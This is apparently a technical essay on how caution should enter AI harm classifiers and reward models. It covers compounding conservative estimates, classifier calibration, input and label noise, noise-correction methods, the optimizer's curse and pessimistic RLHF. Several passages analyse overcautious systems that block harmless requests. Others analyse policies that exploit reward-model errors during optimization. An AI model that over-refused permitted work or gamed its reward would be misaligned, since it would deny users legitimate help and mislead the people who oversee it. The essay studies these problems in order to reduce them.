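Suppose the five factors are independent and lognormal, so their logarithms are normally distributed, and all five logarithms have the same standard deviation σ. Each factor's 95th percentile lies 1.645σ above its median on the logarithmic scale. Multiplying the factors adds their logarithms, so the product of the five percentiles lies 5 × 1.645σ = 8.22σ above the median. But independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the sum is only √5 × σ = 2.24σ. The estimate is therefore about 3.68 standard deviations above the median, or at about the 99.99th percentile. Analysts who meant to accept a 1 in 20 chance of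 underestimating the risk have accepted a chance of about 1 in 8,500.

The size of the exaggeration depends on the spread. If each 95th percentile is three times its median, the product of the 95th percentiles is 243 times the median risk. The true 95th percentile of the risk is about 12 times the median, and the mean is about 3 times the median.

Burmaster and Harris (1993), in *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, accused the EPA of adding caution twice in its program for cleaning up toxic waste sites. The agency had already made its caution explicit by setting a target for the cancer risk after cleanup and ruling that no more than 5–10% of the people potentially exposed should face a higher risk. Its guidance then prescribed methods and exposure figures that added more caution, so the required cleanups were far more protective than the stated goal.

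The EPA's staff generally disagreed that combining upper-end values gives unreasonable results. They said assessors mix upper-end values with typical ones to reach the high end of the range, at around the 90th percentile or above. In the example with five factors, using the 95th percentile for two and the median for the other three gives about the 93rd percentile, which is in the high end. Using the 95th percentile for a third factor raises the result to nearly the 99th. Whether an assessment is reasonable therefore depends on how many cautious inputs it contains, which an official cannot tell from the final number alone.

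Finkel also had a mathematical answer. The mean of a very uncertain quantity lies far above its median, because a few extreme possibilities pull it up. If the standard error is a factor of 25, the mean is almost as high as the 95th percentile. Multiplying the 95th percentiles of five such quantities gives a result only about 1.8 times the mean of their product, even though it is at the product's 99.99th percentile. The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only when uncertainty is enormous. Harm probabilities often can't be that uncertain, because they can't exceed 100%. An estimate of 10%, for example, can be too low by a factor of ten at most.

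Caution can accumulate at many stages in a harm classifier. Annotators may mark doubtful cases as harmful, the developer may keep the strictest of several labels, training may give harmful examples extra weight, an engineer may add a margin for uncertainty, and the system may use the highest score from several models. If each of these five steps doubles the estimated odds of harm, a system set to block at an estimated 1% chance of harm will block when the true chance is about 1 in 3,200.

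Like the critics, Finkel opposed misestimation, where an analyst intends to report the 95th percentile but actually reports the 99.9th. He distinguished it from prudence, where the analyst deliberately chooses the 95th. He wanted the EPA to publish its uncertainty about the numbers in its models so that officials could choose the level of caution openly. For those numbers, his proposal is close to an accurate estimate with a cautious threshold. But he kept the built-in caution for choices between rival scientific models, which have no agreed probabilities. Nichols and Zeckhauser conceded that such choices were a problem for them too, and could suggest only that experts supply subjective probabilities.

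### What a single probability leaves out

Suppose two types of request both have a 2% chance of harm. For the first type, reviewers have read thousands of conversations and found that 2% were harmful. The second type is new, and has a 95% chance of being entirely harmless and a 5% chance of being a new method of attack, in which case 40% of the requests are harmful. This also averages to 2%.

For a single request that the system must either block or allow, the difference doesn't matter. Nichols and Zeckhauser make the same point with a choice between two chemicals. One has a known cancer risk of 1 in 10,000, and the other has a 5% chance of a risk of 1 in 1,000 and is otherwise safe. The second is the better choice because its overall risk is 1 in 20,000, even though it sounds worse.

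The difference matters when one decision covers many requests. If 100,000 arrive, allowing the first type lets through about 2,000 harmful ones, while allowing the second lets through either none or 40,000. An operator might reasonably consider 40,000 harmful answers more than 20 times as bad as 2,000 if, for instance, they would overwhelm the people who respond to abuse. The difference also matters when the operator can learn more. If the second type is an attack, ten randomly chosen conversations will include at least one harmful one more than 99% of the time, so it makes sense to hold these requests back briefly while someone reads ten conversations. For the first type, the operator would learn almost nothing from ten more.

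A probability therefore doesn't always keep all the information a decision needs, and a classifier should also report how uncertain its probability is. That uncertainty is no reason to inflate the probability, because a score of 10% for the new type would hide the fact that a short review could resolve the uncertainty.

Some philosophers and statisticians make the deeper objection that nobody can estimate anything without value judgments. Analysts have to decide which model or hypothesis to accept, and on this view they are morally obliged to consider how bad a mistake would be. MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, replies that the argument rests on a poor description of risk assessment as a series of statistical tests. The reply is fairly convincing for scores, since an analyst who reports a 30% chance of harm has not had to accept or reject anything.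 It is less convincing for labels, because an annotator who must mark a doubtful answer as safe or unsafe has to lean one way or the other, unless the developer also records how many annotators disagreed.

### When a small classifier needs unequal weights

The argument also assumes that training a model for accuracy makes its scores accurate near the threshold. A small model, which developers often use to screen all traffic because it is cheap to run, may be unable to fit every kind of request. Ordinary training will then improve its scores wherever that reduces the total loss most, which may be far from the threshold.

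Take an extreme case, a classifier that can only sort requests into two groups and give each group one score. The operator wants to block at 1%, and the traffic looks like this:

| Type of request | Number | Chance of harm | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,000 | 0.2% | 18 |
| Doubtful | 900 | 2% | 18 |
| Blatant | 100 | 60% | 60 |

With the standard unweighted logarithmic loss, the best split separates the blatant requests from the rest. The ordinary and doubtful requests then share a score of 0.36%, and the system allows both. It misses 36 harmful requests and blocks 40 harmless ones. If each harmful example counts 99 times, the best split separates the ordinary requests from the rest, and the system blocks the doubtful ones too. It then misses 18 harmful requests and blocks 922 harmless ones. With a penalty of 99 for each miss and 1 for each false alarm, the total falls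 from 3,604 to 2,704.

So unequal weights can improve a limited model, and the developer can still remove their effect from the reported score. The weighted classifier gives the doubtful and blatant requests a shared score of 0.89. Dividing the odds by 99 gives 7.8%, the actual share of those requests that are harmful. The operator therefore receives a probability, even though the weights influenced which requests the model learned to distinguish. The case for weights is weaker for large networks. In the image tests of *Misaligned by Design* (2025), Autor, Caplin and colleagues got a lower weighted loss by training without weights and applying a correction afterward.

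### How accurate the probabilities are

A cautious threshold works only as well as the probabilities it is applied to, and those probabilities were poor in recent tests. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, tested 13 harm classifiers on seven public sets of requests and responses. The average calibration error ranged from 8.75% to 25.8%. Ranking items well did not guarantee good probabilities. The largest Qwen3Guard model was the best at ranking harmful items above harmless ones, but it had an error of 13.8%.

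Hu found that all six general-purpose language models in the main comparison were overconfident. The standard correction is temperature scaling, which divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant T to pull extreme scores toward 50%. Fitting one T per model reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. The best T was 2.7 for OLMo and 9 for Llama-3.1-8B. With T = 2.7, a raw score of 1% becomes about 15%. An operator who sets a cutoff of 1% on the raw scores therefore allows items with up to about a 15% chance of being harmful, at least on test data like Hu's.

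In live traffic, another error has the opposite effect and makes scores too high. Half of Hu's test items were harmful, and Lek and colleagues likewise assume equal shares of safe and unsafe text when they convert their classifier's score into a probability. If only 1% of real traffic is harmful and nothing else differs, the true odds of harm are 99 times lower than such a score implies. A corrected score of 1% would then mean a true chance of about 1 in 10,000. This is the same double count as with the weighted classifier, except that here nobody intended the scores to be cautious. For OLMo, with both errors combined, a raw cutoff of 1% would correspond to a true chance of about 0.18%.

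These results weaken the case for relying on the threshold alone, but they do not favor deliberate bias either. A developer who doesn't know whether a score already leans toward or away from flagging cannot predict what an added margin will do. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items and needed no more caution, while OLMo needed a great deal. The lean can also depend on formatting. It reversed in 4 of 12 tests when Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". It is better to measure the error and correct it, using data with a realistic share of harmful cases.

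That takes a lot of data at low thresholds. To confirm, within 0.2 percentage points, that items scored 1% are harmful 1% of the time, reviewers would need about 9,500 randomly chosen items with scores near 1%. Hu's whole benchmark has about 1,400 items. The models in these studies are mostly small and older, so an operator cannot assume the same corrections apply to a current system.

Corrections also fail when the inputs change. Liu and colleagues found that the classifier WildGuard identified harmful requests very well on a set of jailbreak attacks, with an F1 score of 92.8, but had a calibration error of 34.9%. Another classifier, Llama-Guard, had a calibration error of 10.5% on one language model's responses and 49.4% on another's. A temperature fitted to last month's traffic may be wrong for a new attack. This is the strongest objection to the argument from accuracy, because attackers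 look for inputs that a classifier misjudges, and training a model to maximize a score has a similar effect. An operator can respond by widening the stated uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs and blocking more of them, but only if the classifier can recognize them as unfamiliar.

### Who controls the threshold

A company can change a threshold in a minute, and a product team may gradually raise it if customers complain about refusals. Retraining a classifier is slow and expensive, so caution built into its estimates may last longer. The National Academies see a similar advantage in fixed default assumptions, which leave less room to adjust each assessment to get the answer someone wanted.

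Developers can also face pressure to be too cautious. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the US Food and Drug Administration worries far more about approving a harmful drug than about holding back a useful one, partly because it wants to avoid blame. A company that fears bad press about its chatbot may likewise set a much stricter threshold than its own view of the harm from each kind of error would justify. Adding caution to the probability estimate as well would make the chatbot even more overcautious.

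Hidden caution is also weak protection against a team that wants fewer refusals. Once the team notices that few of the blocked requests are harmful, it can raise the threshold, and without accurate probabilities it has no good way to know when it has gone too far. A company worried about this can require written reasons and a second approval for any change to the threshold. It can also publish how much worse it considers a harmful response than a needless refusal, as implied by the threshold.

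## How measurement error and wrong labels move the boundary

A harm score can be wrong even when training works perfectly, because the training data contains errors. These include input errors, such as a poor guess at what a user intends, and label errors, such as a harmful answer marked as safe. They can make the learned harm boundary too strict or too lax, and the direction often depends on the threshold, so a developer who leans toward caution to compensate may not correct them.

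### Noise in the inputs

Suppose a small model rates how hazardous each chemistry request is, and a harm classifier uses the rating as its input. The same request gets a slightly different rating each time. The rating is w = x + u, where x is the true hazard and u is noise that averages zero and is unrelated to anything else. Statisticians call this classical measurement error. Suppose the amount of harm, y, rises linearly with the true hazard, so that y = βx + e, where e covers all other influences.

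A regression of y on w estimates the slope as cov(w, y) / var(w). The noise has no connection with harm, so the covariance is still β × var(x). But the noise does spread the ratings out, so var(w) = var(x) + var(u). The estimated slope is therefore

β × var(x) / (var(x) + var(u)).

If the true hazard has a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of 0.25, the estimated slope shrinks from β to 0.8β. This flattening, called attenuation, happens because extreme ratings are partly due to noise. If the average hazard is zero, requests rated 2 have an average true hazard of only 1.6. The flattened line still passes through the average case, so as a function of true hazard, it overstates harm for requests of below-average hazard and understates it for those above average.

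Van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020) explain in *Reflection on modern methods* that a larger sample makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias. They trace the attenuation formula to the psychologist Charles Spearman, more than a century ago, and warn against treating it as a law, because with several inputs the bias can go either way. Suppose the classifier also sees whether a request is about chemistry, which has a correlation of 0.5 with the true hazard but no effect of its own. The regression then gives the noisy rating a weight of 0.75β and the topic a weight of 0.125β. Harmless chemistry questions score too high because the regression uses the topic to compensate for error in the rating.

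### A worked risk curve

Harm probabilities follow a curve, so the effect of noise depends on the risk threshold. Suppose the true hazard x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the probability of harm is Φ(2x − 6), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The risk is then 1% at x = 1.84 and 50% at x = 3.

Now add noise with a variance of 0.25. Given a rating w, the true hazard is normally distributed with mean 0.8w and variance 0.2. Averaging the risk over that distribution gives

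P(harm given w) = Φ((1.6w − 6) / √1.8).

The 1.6 is the old slope of 2 times the attenuation factor of 0.8. The √1.8 comes from the remaining uncertainty about x, which flattens the curve further. The boundaries move as follows:

| Threshold | Boundary, exact ratings | Boundary, noisy ratings | Share blocked, exact | Share blocked, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.00 | 3.75 | 0.13% | 0.04% |
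| 10% | 2.36 | 2.68 | 0.92% | 0.84% |
| 1% | 1.84 | 1.80 | 3.3% | 5.4% |
| 0.1% | 1.45 | 1.16 | 7.3% | 15.0% |

At a threshold of 50%, noise makes the system more permissive. At 1%, noise hardly moves the boundary, but the system blocks over 60% more requests, mainly because noisy ratings are more spread out and more of them fall above the boundary. Noise starts to increase the share of requests blocked when the threshold is below about 8%. The extra blocking at 1% doesn't make the system safer, since it misses about 11% of harmful requests, compared with about 5% for the system without noise.

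Air pollution research has a similar problem. Glasgow, Ramkrishnan and Smith (2022), in *A simulation-based assessment of the ability to detect thresholds*, simulated 100 cities of 20,000 people in which fine particles were harmless below a set concentration. When they added noise to the pollution measurements, the apparent safe level and the estimated increase in deaths above it both fell. Someone relying on such a study would overestimate the harm from fairly clean air and underestimate the harm from dirty air.

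Adding the same cautious bias to every score cannot correct a curve that is too cautious at some thresholds and too permissive at others. Suppose a developer doubles the odds of harm in every score from the noisy system. At a threshold of 1%, the share blocked rises from 5.4% to 7.7%, although it was already higher than with exact ratings. At a threshold of 50%, the boundary only moves from 3.75 to 3.39, which is still more permissive than 3.

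### When the flattened curve is the right one

The flattened curve needs no correction if the ratings in use are as noisy as those in training and the requests are of the same kind. Half of the requests rated 3.75 are harmful, compared with only 19% of those rated 3. The operator never sees the true hazard, so the best available prediction is the one based on the rating. More accurate ratings would improve that prediction.

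The curve gives the wrong risk when the noise in the ratings changes. Suppose the developer switches to a rating model whose ratings are exact but keeps the old classifier. The classifier still estimates a 50% risk for a request rated 3.75, but the true risk is now 93%. The opposite mistake is to train on careful expert ratings and deploy with noisy automatic ones. The classifier then estimates a 50% risk for requests whose true risk is 19%. At a rating of 1, it estimates about 0.003%, but the true risk is 16 times higher.

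*Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* (Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues, 2019) simulated medical prediction models whose inputs were measured with different amounts of random noise in development and in use. It reported the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted log-odds vary as much as they should. The slope was 1 when the noise was the same in both settings. It fell to 0.38 when measurements were noisier in use, meaning that the predictions were far too extreme, and rose to 3.1 when measurements were cleaner, meaning that the predictions were not nearly extreme enough. In the cleaner case, the models also got better at ranking patients by risk. A developer who upgrades a rating model could therefore see better benchmark results while the old threshold becomes wrong, and should refit the classifier after every such change.

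A change in the mix of requests has a similar effect. If attackers raise the average hazard from 0 to 1, a request rated 1.80 is more likely to have a true hazard above 1.80, and the risk at that rating rises from 1% to 2.1%. If the ratings were exact, the curve would still be correct, because the risk at each level of true hazard has not changed.

### Wrong labels

Label errors change the probability itself. Suppose annotators flip 5% of labels at random, whether the case is harmful or not. A request with a true chance of harm p then gets the label "harmful" with probability

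q = 0.95p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.9p,

and a perfectly trained classifier learns q. No request can score below 5%, so an operator who blocks at 1% blocks everything. To get a true threshold of 1%, the operator has to block at 5.9%. A threshold of 50% needs no change.

At low thresholds, this correction is sensitive to small errors in the estimated flip rate. A cutoff of 5.9% lets through true risks of up to 2.1% if the flip rate is really 4%, but blocks everything if it is 6%.

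Annotators may also err mostly in one direction. If they miss 30% of harms and never flag a harmless case, then q = 0.7p, and a nominal threshold of 1% admits true risks of up to 1.43%. The scores are too low here, and raising them by an amount based on the measured miss rate makes the estimate accurate. A few false flags can reverse the direction of the error. If the same annotators also flag 1% of harmless cases, then q = 0.01 + 0.69p, and the 1% threshold blocks everything again.

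Real label errors are rarely so uniform. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) describes errors that depend on the true class or on the individual example as more realistic than errors that are equally likely everywhere. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) found that human errors correlate with features of the text, so a model can learn them as if they were part of the task.

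Suppose annotators miss 5% of plainly worded harms and 80% of coded ones, and a third of all harms are coded. The overall miss rate is 30%, and the obvious correction is to lower the threshold from 1% to 0.7%. The system then blocks plain requests at a true risk of 0.74% but coded ones only at 3.5%. Doubling the caution would still leave coded requests at 1.75%, and would make the system needlessly strict on plain ones. (Cost models fitted to comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model can also underestimate harm for reasons unrelated to wrong labels.)

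### How many labels are wrong

*Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof et al., 2026) relabeled difficult prompts from WildGuardMix, a public data set for training harm classifiers. Difficult prompts were those that a set of smaller classifiers gave a 35–65% chance of being harmful. New annotators changed the label on 27.5% of them, 15.2% from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. If the new labels are right, a general shift toward "harmful" would have fixed slightly more than half of the errors and made the rest worse.

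The new labels may also contain errors. Six university students produced them, typically spending about a minute per prompt, and they agreed with each other only moderately (kappa was 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Training a classifier on the new labels instead of the old ones raised its average F1 score from 0.800 to 0.811, a small gain given that more than a quarter of the labels had changed.

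The 27.5% figure also doesn't apply to ordinary prompts. When researchers select cases that are hard for models, they also select mislabeled cases, because a correct answer counts as an error when the label is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that, in a set of photographs, 67% of the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong were mislabeled.

Five reviewers checked every record in *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark made of records of AI agents at work. They changed only a few of the safe or unsafe labels, but made 165 corrections to finer labels, such as the source of the risk or the type of harm. Automatic filters had already removed many obvious errors, so this data set was cleaner than most. An operator who sets a different threshold for each type of harm would rely on the finer labels, which were less reliable than the safe or unsafe ones. *Protect* (2025) reports that many labels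 in some older data sets came from keywords and had high rates of error in both directions.

### When annotators disagree about what is harmful

Two annotators can agree on most cases and still draw different boundaries. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people and a language model judged 1,050 pairs of prompts and responses. All three gave the same label to 90% of the pairs, but one person marked 103 pairs as harmful, the other 161, and the model 163. If the difference between the two people were spread evenly over all kinds of harm, a 1% risk limit set using the first person's labels would allow risks of up to about 1.6% by the second person's.

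*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates three reasons why annotators disagree. The researchers fitted a simple model to each annotator's labels to see which features of a conversation led that person to call it unsafe. In a set of 350 conversations, each rated by 123 people, some raters had misunderstood the task and judged the whole exchange, including the user's message, instead of only the AI's response. Others had read an unclear policy differently, for instance on whether changing the subject is a safe response to a harmful remark. Demographic groups also differed in ways that may reflect different values. Better training of annotators can fix misunderstandings, and a clearer policy can settle some of the ambiguity. Where raters disagree because their values differ, neither remedy works, and there may be no single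 true boundary for the estimate to match.

*DisaBench* (2026), a benchmark of harms to disabled people, shows how much the measured rate of harm can depend on how disputed labels are resolved. Annotators disagreed on 143 of 525 pairs of prompts and responses. A fifth rater called 57 of these harmful, which put the overall harm rate at 23.6%. The rate would have been about 13% if every disputed pair had been counted as safe, and 40% if every one had been counted as harmful. The annotators also tended to rate harms closest to their own disability as the most serious, so the choice of annotators can move the boundary before any training starts.

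When annotators disagree, developers usually take a majority vote, which gives a response that 45% of people consider harmful the same label as one that nobody objects to. It is better to have the classifier estimate what share of a specified group would call the response harmful. A developer can survey the group to check whether that estimate is accurate or biased. The operator can then decide to block the response when, say, a fifth of the group objects. Marking a response as harmful whenever anyone objects would hide that decision in the labels and make the system stricter each time the developer hired another annotator.

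### Correcting the errors

Statisticians have several ways to correct for measurement error without a deliberate bias toward caution. One of them, regression calibration, replaces each noisy rating with the best guess at the true value and then fits the curve. The developer first needs to measure how noisy the ratings are, which can be done by rating some requests twice. The variance of the difference between the two ratings is twice the noise variance, so if the difference has a variance of 0.5, the noise variance is 0.25. In the worked example, the best guess for a request rated w is 0.8w.

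Simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX) deliberately adds noise, measures how the boundary moves, and extrapolates back to zero noise. In the example, the 50% boundary is at 3.75 with a noise variance of 0.25. Raising the variance to 0.5 moves it to 4.5, and raising it to 0.75 moves it to 5.25. Each step adds 0.75, so going one step back, to zero noise, gives the correct answer of 3. The 1% boundary moves less regularly, from 1.80 to 1.83 and then 1.90, and a quadratic curve through those points leads back to 1.79.

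The table compares the resulting boundaries for a developer who trained on noisy ratings and will deploy with exact ones:

| Method | 50% boundary | True risk there | 1% boundary | True risk there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True curve | 3.00 | 50% | 1.84 | 1% |
| No correction | 3.75 | 93% | 1.80 | 0.8% |
| Regression calibration | 3.00 | 50% | 1.44 | 0.09% |
| SIMEX | 3.00 | 50% | 1.79 | 0.8% |

Regression calibration corrects the 50% boundary but leaves the 1% boundary much further off than no correction would. It removes the attenuation factor but doesn't account for the remaining uncertainty about each request, which raises the apparent risk of mild cases. A developer who knows the exact shape of the curve can correct for that too, but in practice developers don't know it.

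A large blinded comparison also favored SIMEX. Separate teams wrote programs for each method without knowing the true curves, and another team scored the results. *Methods for Adjusting for Covariate Measurement Error in Flexible Modeling* (Thiébaut, Perperoglou and colleagues, 2026) describes the first round, in which the best SIMEX version had an average squared error of 0.0047, compared with 0.0113 for no correction and at least 0.021 for regression calibration. Corrections can raise total error because they increase variance while reducing bias. That round used only five data sets. *Methods for adjusting for covariate measurement error in flexible modelling* (Sedki, Perperoglou and colleagues, 2026) reports the final round, which used 1,500. SIMEX again did best overall and regression calibration was among the runners-up, but no method did best everywhere. The scoring covered only the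 middle 95% of true values. In the worked example, that range includes the 1% boundary but not the 50% boundary, so these results provide little evidence about the most hazardous requests.

If nobody has measured the noise, a developer can try several plausible values. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* describes how to do this for both methods. But in the example, assuming a noise variance of 0.5, twice the real figure, makes SIMEX put the 50% boundary at 2.25, where the true risk is only 7%. Both methods suit numerical inputs better than raw text, because it is unclear what adding a known amount of noise to a sentence would mean.

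For wrong labels, the counterpart is a noise-corrected loss. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) gives the formula for two classes. If annotators miss a share m of harms and wrongly flag a share f of harmless cases, the corrected losses are

for a "harmful" label: ((1 − f) × L(harmful) − m × L(harmless)) / (1 − m − f),

for a "harmless" label: ((1 − m) × L(harmless) − f × L(harmful)) / (1 − m − f),

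where L(harmful) is the ordinary loss if the case is harmful, and L(harmless) the loss if it is not. Averaged over the annotators' errors, the corrected loss equals the ordinary loss on correct labels. With m = 0.3 and f = 0, each case labeled harmful counts as 1.43 harmful cases and minus 0.43 harmless ones. Take 1,000 requests of which 10 are harmful and annotators found 7. The corrected count is 7 × 1.43 = 10 harmful cases and 993 − 7 × 0.43 = 990 harmless ones, which is exactly right.

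The method needs the error rates. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) notes that estimating them from the noisy labels alone usually requires some "perfect" examples, whose class is beyond doubt. A developer could count how many unmistakable requests for weapon recipes the annotators marked as safe. But annotators seldom miss such requests, so this would underestimate how often they miss coded ones, and the corrected scores for coded requests would still be too low.

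Relabeling avoids that assumption, but it takes a lot of work because reviewers have to look for missed harms among the cases marked safe. If 1% of requests are harmful and annotators missed 30% of them, checking 10,000 randomly chosen "safe" cases will find only about 30 errors. Checking the cases where a classifier disagrees with the label finds errors much faster, but doesn't show how common they are. A developer can do both, using the random sample to estimate the error rates and the targeted one to correct the training data. Even a careful random check describes only the cases in the sample, and training that rewards low harm scores will favor answers whose harm the model underestimates.

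## Why optimization makes an unbiased reward model too optimistic

Suppose a cost model's estimates are right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. A language model writes 1,000 answers to the household question, all with a true cost of 2, and the system keeps the one with the lowest estimate. That estimate will average −1.24, so the answer easily meets a limit of 1 even though its true cost is 2. This happens without any bias in the individual estimates, because the system picks the answer with the most favorable error.

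*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. If all the options are equally good, the estimate for the best-looking one is too favorable by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three options, 1.54 with 10, 2.51 with 100 and 3.24 with 1,000. Bidders for contracts face a similar "winner's curse", because the lowest bidder is often the one who most underestimated the cost of the job.

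Real differences between the options weaken the curse. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, and the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time. At two standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. These figures come from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), which fixed a simulation error in the original paper. The original had put the disappointments at 0.22 and 0.05.

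### When the curse also leads to bad choices

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post, points out that the optimizer may be choosing well and only overestimating how good its choice is. The highest estimate is still the best bet if the options seemed alike before they were estimated and all the estimates are equally noisy, but not if some estimates are much noisier than others.

Suppose a reward model scores one familiar answer correctly at 1. It also scores 100 unfamiliar answers whose true reward is 0, with errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking unfamiliar answer scores 2.51 on average, so the system almost always picks it and gets 0 instead of 1. Pessimism helps if the penalty is large enough:

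| Standard deviations subtracted | How often the system picks an unfamiliar answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | almost always |
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 3 | 0.3% |

The right penalty depends on how many answers the search covers. With 10,000 unfamiliar answers, subtracting three standard deviations from each one's score would still let one of them win 27% of the time. A developer who tests a penalty on ordinary answers can therefore find it too small after training, because training searches through far more answers.

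### Pessimism with a reward learned from comparisons

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) works out what pessimism achieves when the reward is estimated from human comparisons. It describes each answer by a list of d known features, φ, and assumes the answer's reward is a weighted sum of these features, θ·φ. Annotators compare n pairs of answers and choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. The maximum likelihood estimate, θ̂, is the set of weights that makes their choices most probable.

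How accurate each weight is depends on which answers the annotators compared. If both answers in every pair contain exact quantities, the comparisons carry no information about whether quantities are good or bad. Let x be the difference between the features of the two answers in a pair. Zhu and colleagues measure coverage with the matrix

Σ = (1/n) × the sum of xxᵀ over all pairs.

For any combination of features u, the number uᵀΣu is the average squared difference between the compared answers along u. A small number means poor coverage. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the weights satisfies

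√((θ̂ − θ)ᵀ Σ (θ̂ − θ)) ≤ f, where f = C × √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)).

C is a constant, and γ shrinks as the range of possible rewards grows. (If Σ has no inverse, the full version adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to Σ and a matching term to f.) The plausible weights therefore form an ellipsoid around θ̂ that is narrow in well-covered directions and long in poorly covered ones.

A policy is a rule for choosing answers. The greedy policy maximizes the average reward according to θ̂. The pessimistic policy maximizes the lowest average reward that any plausible weights would give, a relative of judging an action by the most cautious plausible theory. This works out to

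θ̂·z − f × √(zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z),

where z is the average of the policy's features minus those of a reference answer. The reference is needed because comparisons reveal only differences, and Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common features in the data.

The guarantee takes three steps. If the true weights are in the ellipsoid, the pessimistic value of a policy never exceeds its true value. The chosen policy has at least as high a pessimistic value as the best policy. Its true reward can therefore fall short of the best policy's only by as much as pessimism undervalues the best policy, which is at most

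2f × √(z*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ z*),

with z* the features of the best policy. For a given level of coverage, this shrinks at a rate of about √(d/n), so four times as many comparisons halve the shortfall. The data has to cover the best policy well, but it need not cover the bad ones. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can beat this rate in the worst case, apart from a constant factor.

### Four answers that defeat the greedy policy

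The greedy policy has no such guarantee. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which its average shortfall is at least 0.1 for every n above 1. With features borrowed from the household question, the answers are:

| Answer | Exact quantities | Safety warning | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | −0.9 |
| 2 | yes | no | −1 |
| 3 | no | no | 0 |
| 4 | no | yes | 0.1 |

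Annotators compare answers 1 and 2 in every pair but one, and answers 2 and 3 in the remaining pair. They therefore provide plenty of evidence about warnings and a single vote about quantities. Answer 2 is one point worse than answer 3, so under the Bradley-Terry model it wins that vote 27% of the time. The fitted model then gives exact quantities a positive weight, and the greedy policy chooses answer 1 or 2, which is at least one point worse than answer 4. More comparisons of answers 1 and 2 don't help, because both contain quantities. (The published proof covers n above 500, but the same reasoning works for smaller n.)

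The coverage of quantities is 1/n, so the factor √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z) for answers 1 and 2 grows like √n and cancels the decline in f. The pessimistic policy's penalty on these answers therefore stays large however many pairs the annotators compare. Answer 4 differs from answer 3 only in its warning, so its penalty shrinks as n grows. The pessimistic policy chooses answer 3 and loses 0.1 when there are few comparisons, but it chooses answer 4 once there are enough.

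Both policies use the same fitted weights, θ̂, and the pessimism enters only through Σ, when the policy is chosen. The result therefore supports tracking uncertainty and using it in training, but it doesn't require a biased reward model. Caution does have to come before deployment, because a threshold on the finished system can block answer 1 but can't make a model that learned to write answer 1 produce answer 4 instead.

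The theory doesn't closely describe a real language model. It assumes a linear reward with fixed features, and 1/γ grows exponentially with the range of rewards, so the guaranteed limit on the shortfall can be too large to be useful. For nonlinear rewards, Zhu and colleagues' error bound contains a term that remains no matter how much data there is. They note that their algorithm may not work directly with neural networks and point to substitutes, such as a penalty for drifting from the original model. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) applies a similar covariance penalty to a neural reward model's internal features.

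### Ensembles of reward models

A more common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. The lowest score in such an ensemble is meaningful only if the models share a zero point, which comparisons alone don't set. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) adds a training penalty that sets one by keeping the sum of each pair's scores close to zero.

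In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judgment and flipped 25% of its labels to imitate human disagreement. They combined the five scores in three ways: the mean, and two pessimistic rules, the minimum and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. When the system kept the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 answers, true quality eventually fell if it used the mean, but not if it used either pessimistic rule. In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules also needed a small penalty for drifting from the original model. A single reward model needed a drift penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced quality.

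Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data for two of their three tasks and found much less benefit from pessimism. The plain mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse. Most of the gain therefore came from averaging, which cancels independent errors and makes the estimate more accurate without making it more cautious. They may have found less benefit because they picked the best of at most 64 answers, which left fewer extreme errors to exploit.

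Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules are versions of one formula,

−β × log E[e^(−r/β)],

where the average runs over the possible rewards r. This is the LINEX estimate with a = 1/β. A very large β gives the mean and a very small one gives the minimum. For normally distributed uncertainty, the result is the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. Using that shortcut on other distributions can go badly wrong. If eight of ten models score an answer at 1, two score it at −1, and β is 0.1, the shortcut gives about −3, which is lower than any model's score. The full formula gives −0.84. The variance is also hard to estimate from a few models, with a typical error of about 71% for an ensemble of five.

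### Errors that all members share

Suppose model i gives an answer the score r + b + eᵢ, where r is the true reward, b is an error that all the models share, and eᵢ is the model's own error. The differences between the models' scores depend only on the eᵢ. A large positive b raises every model's score, so the mean and the minimum both rise while the variance penalty stays the same.

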